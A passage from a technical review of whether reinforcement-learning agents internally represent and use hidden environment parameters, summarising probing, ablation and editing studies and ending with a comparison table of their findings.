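*Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on six kinds of task and also found a mismatch. In one task, a cart on a track must find out from noisy distance readings which of two points is its goal. Ordinary recurrent agents often chose almost as well as the ideal player, but their memories didn't match its belief closely. A likely reason is that the network keeps several different memories for the same belief. For instance, it may also remember the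 order of the wins and losses, which the ideal player can ignore. The counts can then be worked out from the memory, but the exact memory can't be worked out from the counts.

Kuo and colleagues got a closer match by training a separate module to predict the next observation and reward. They gave the policy only this module's small summary of the history. In a task where the agent had to give up reward for a hint before it could choose well, only agents with this design learned the best policy. The design also makes editing easier, because the past can affect the action only through the summary.

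These results call for caution with probes for friction or mass, because a policy can behave almost perfectly without an internal estimate that corresponds one-to-one with the parameter. An edit that targets such an estimate may therefore change only part of what the policy uses.

### The nearest test of a hidden environment

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* reports the experiment closest to editing an environment parameter. A recurrent agent explored a 10 × 10 maze but could see only the 3 × 3 block of squares around it. After reaching the goal, it returned to the start but kept its memory. The maze layout was therefore hidden and constant, like the friction of a floor.

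As the first section described, the agent converged about five times faster when it started with a memory that had already settled in the same maze, unless the experimenters randomized the dimensions most correlated with its route. Damage to the memory can't explain this speedup.

They had chosen these dimensions by comparing thousands of settled memories with the shapes of the corresponding routes, so the memory may hold a habitual path rather than a map of the maze. The result shows that the right memory content helps, but the paper reports no run with the memory from a different maze. If an agent with such a memory headed for the other maze's goal, that would show that the content determines where the agent goes.

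The agent in this test learned by evolution strategies, which make random changes to the weights and keep what works, rather than by the gradient methods used to train the robot policies in this reference. Nobody appears to have run an equivalent experiment on a robot, although the experimental method would carry over.

### All the claims side by side

The table covers the claims in this report about networks that act in, or predict, an environment. "Removed" and "edited" refer to the decoded information unless otherwise noted. A dash means the study reports no such test or the test doesn't apply.

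| Claim | Decoded | Controlled | Removed | Edited | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akkaya and colleagues: size of a cube or block, robot hand | Up to 83% | Near chance at first step | Whole memory only | — | Decodable, use untested |
| Eschmann and colleagues: thrust-to-weight ratio, quadrotors | R² 0.949 | — | — | — | Decodable, use untested |
| Siekmann and colleagues: pelvis centre of mass, Cassie | Error 30.8% | Policies trained without randomization: 62.4% | — | — | Training helps decoding, use untested |
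| Pan and colleagues: slope of the terrain, humanoid | R² 0.66 | New environments | — | — | Decodable, use untested |
| Zhang and colleagues: physical parameters of a drone | As a distribution | Single prediction, random parameters | — | — | Decodable, weak sign of use |
| Lambrechts and colleagues: belief about the hidden state | Rises with reward | Irrelevant variables | — | — | Linked to reward, use untested |
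| Kumar and colleagues, Qi and colleagues: environment vector | Separate input | Policy trained without it | Large loss | — | Vector used, single parameters untested |
| *Perceptive Behavior Foundation Model*: height map | Separate input | Second policy that ignored its map | Large loss | Foot lift moved | Used |
| *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*: maze | Correlated with route | Random networks | Advantage lost | Right memory sped up the agent | Used, but as a map or a route is unclear |
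| Wijmans and colleagues: floor plan of a house | 32.5% overlap | Untrained network: 12.5% | Older memory only | Memory helped a second agent | Useful, use by first agent untested |
| Mikulik and colleagues: wins and losses | Mapped both ways | Untrained networks | — | Whole memory built from counts | Probably used |
| Kuo and colleagues: belief | Poor match in ordinary agents | Agents with a prediction module | — | Whole-memory mapping | Good policies without a clean belief |
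| Bush and colleagues: Sokoban plan | Far better than from the board | Random vectors | — | 56–99% | Used |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024: direction of a box | F1 86.4 | Other probes | — | 49.3% | Used |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024: next box, next target | F1 74.2 and 54.3 | Other probes | — | About 5% | Weak effect, unsettled |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025: path channels | Predict later moves | Other channels | Solve rate fell 57.6% | 86.3% for boxes, 53.2% for the agent | Used |
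| Jenner and colleagues: later chess moves | Yes | Other squares | Attention heads disabled | Swaps at single squares | Used in selected puzzles |
| Askari and colleagues: later stops on a route | Yes | Random directions, unrelated stops | — | Shifted the next choice | Some use |
| *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*: partner's goal | F1 0.903 | Random vectors | — | Little more than random | Unsettled |
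| Arghal and colleagues: map of a grid | Up to 75.7% | Swaps that should change nothing | — | 0 of 456 single-layer swaps | Unsettled |
| Jin and colleagues: target named in an instruction | Yes | Reworded instructions | — | Limited effect | Barely affects movement |
| *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains*: location of a target | — | Other object in the same place: at most 2.2% | — | Almost 70% of the way | Used |
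| Jeong and colleagues: height of a mug | R² 0.956 | Random directions | — | Probe's direction failed, another worked | Steerable, use unsettled |
| Aadithiyan: recent prediction errors | Yes | 50 random directions | Predictions did not clearly change | — | Use unproven |
| Liu and Chen: velocity of a disc, in a network that predicts motion | — | Random edits, wrong disc | — | 71–100% | Used |
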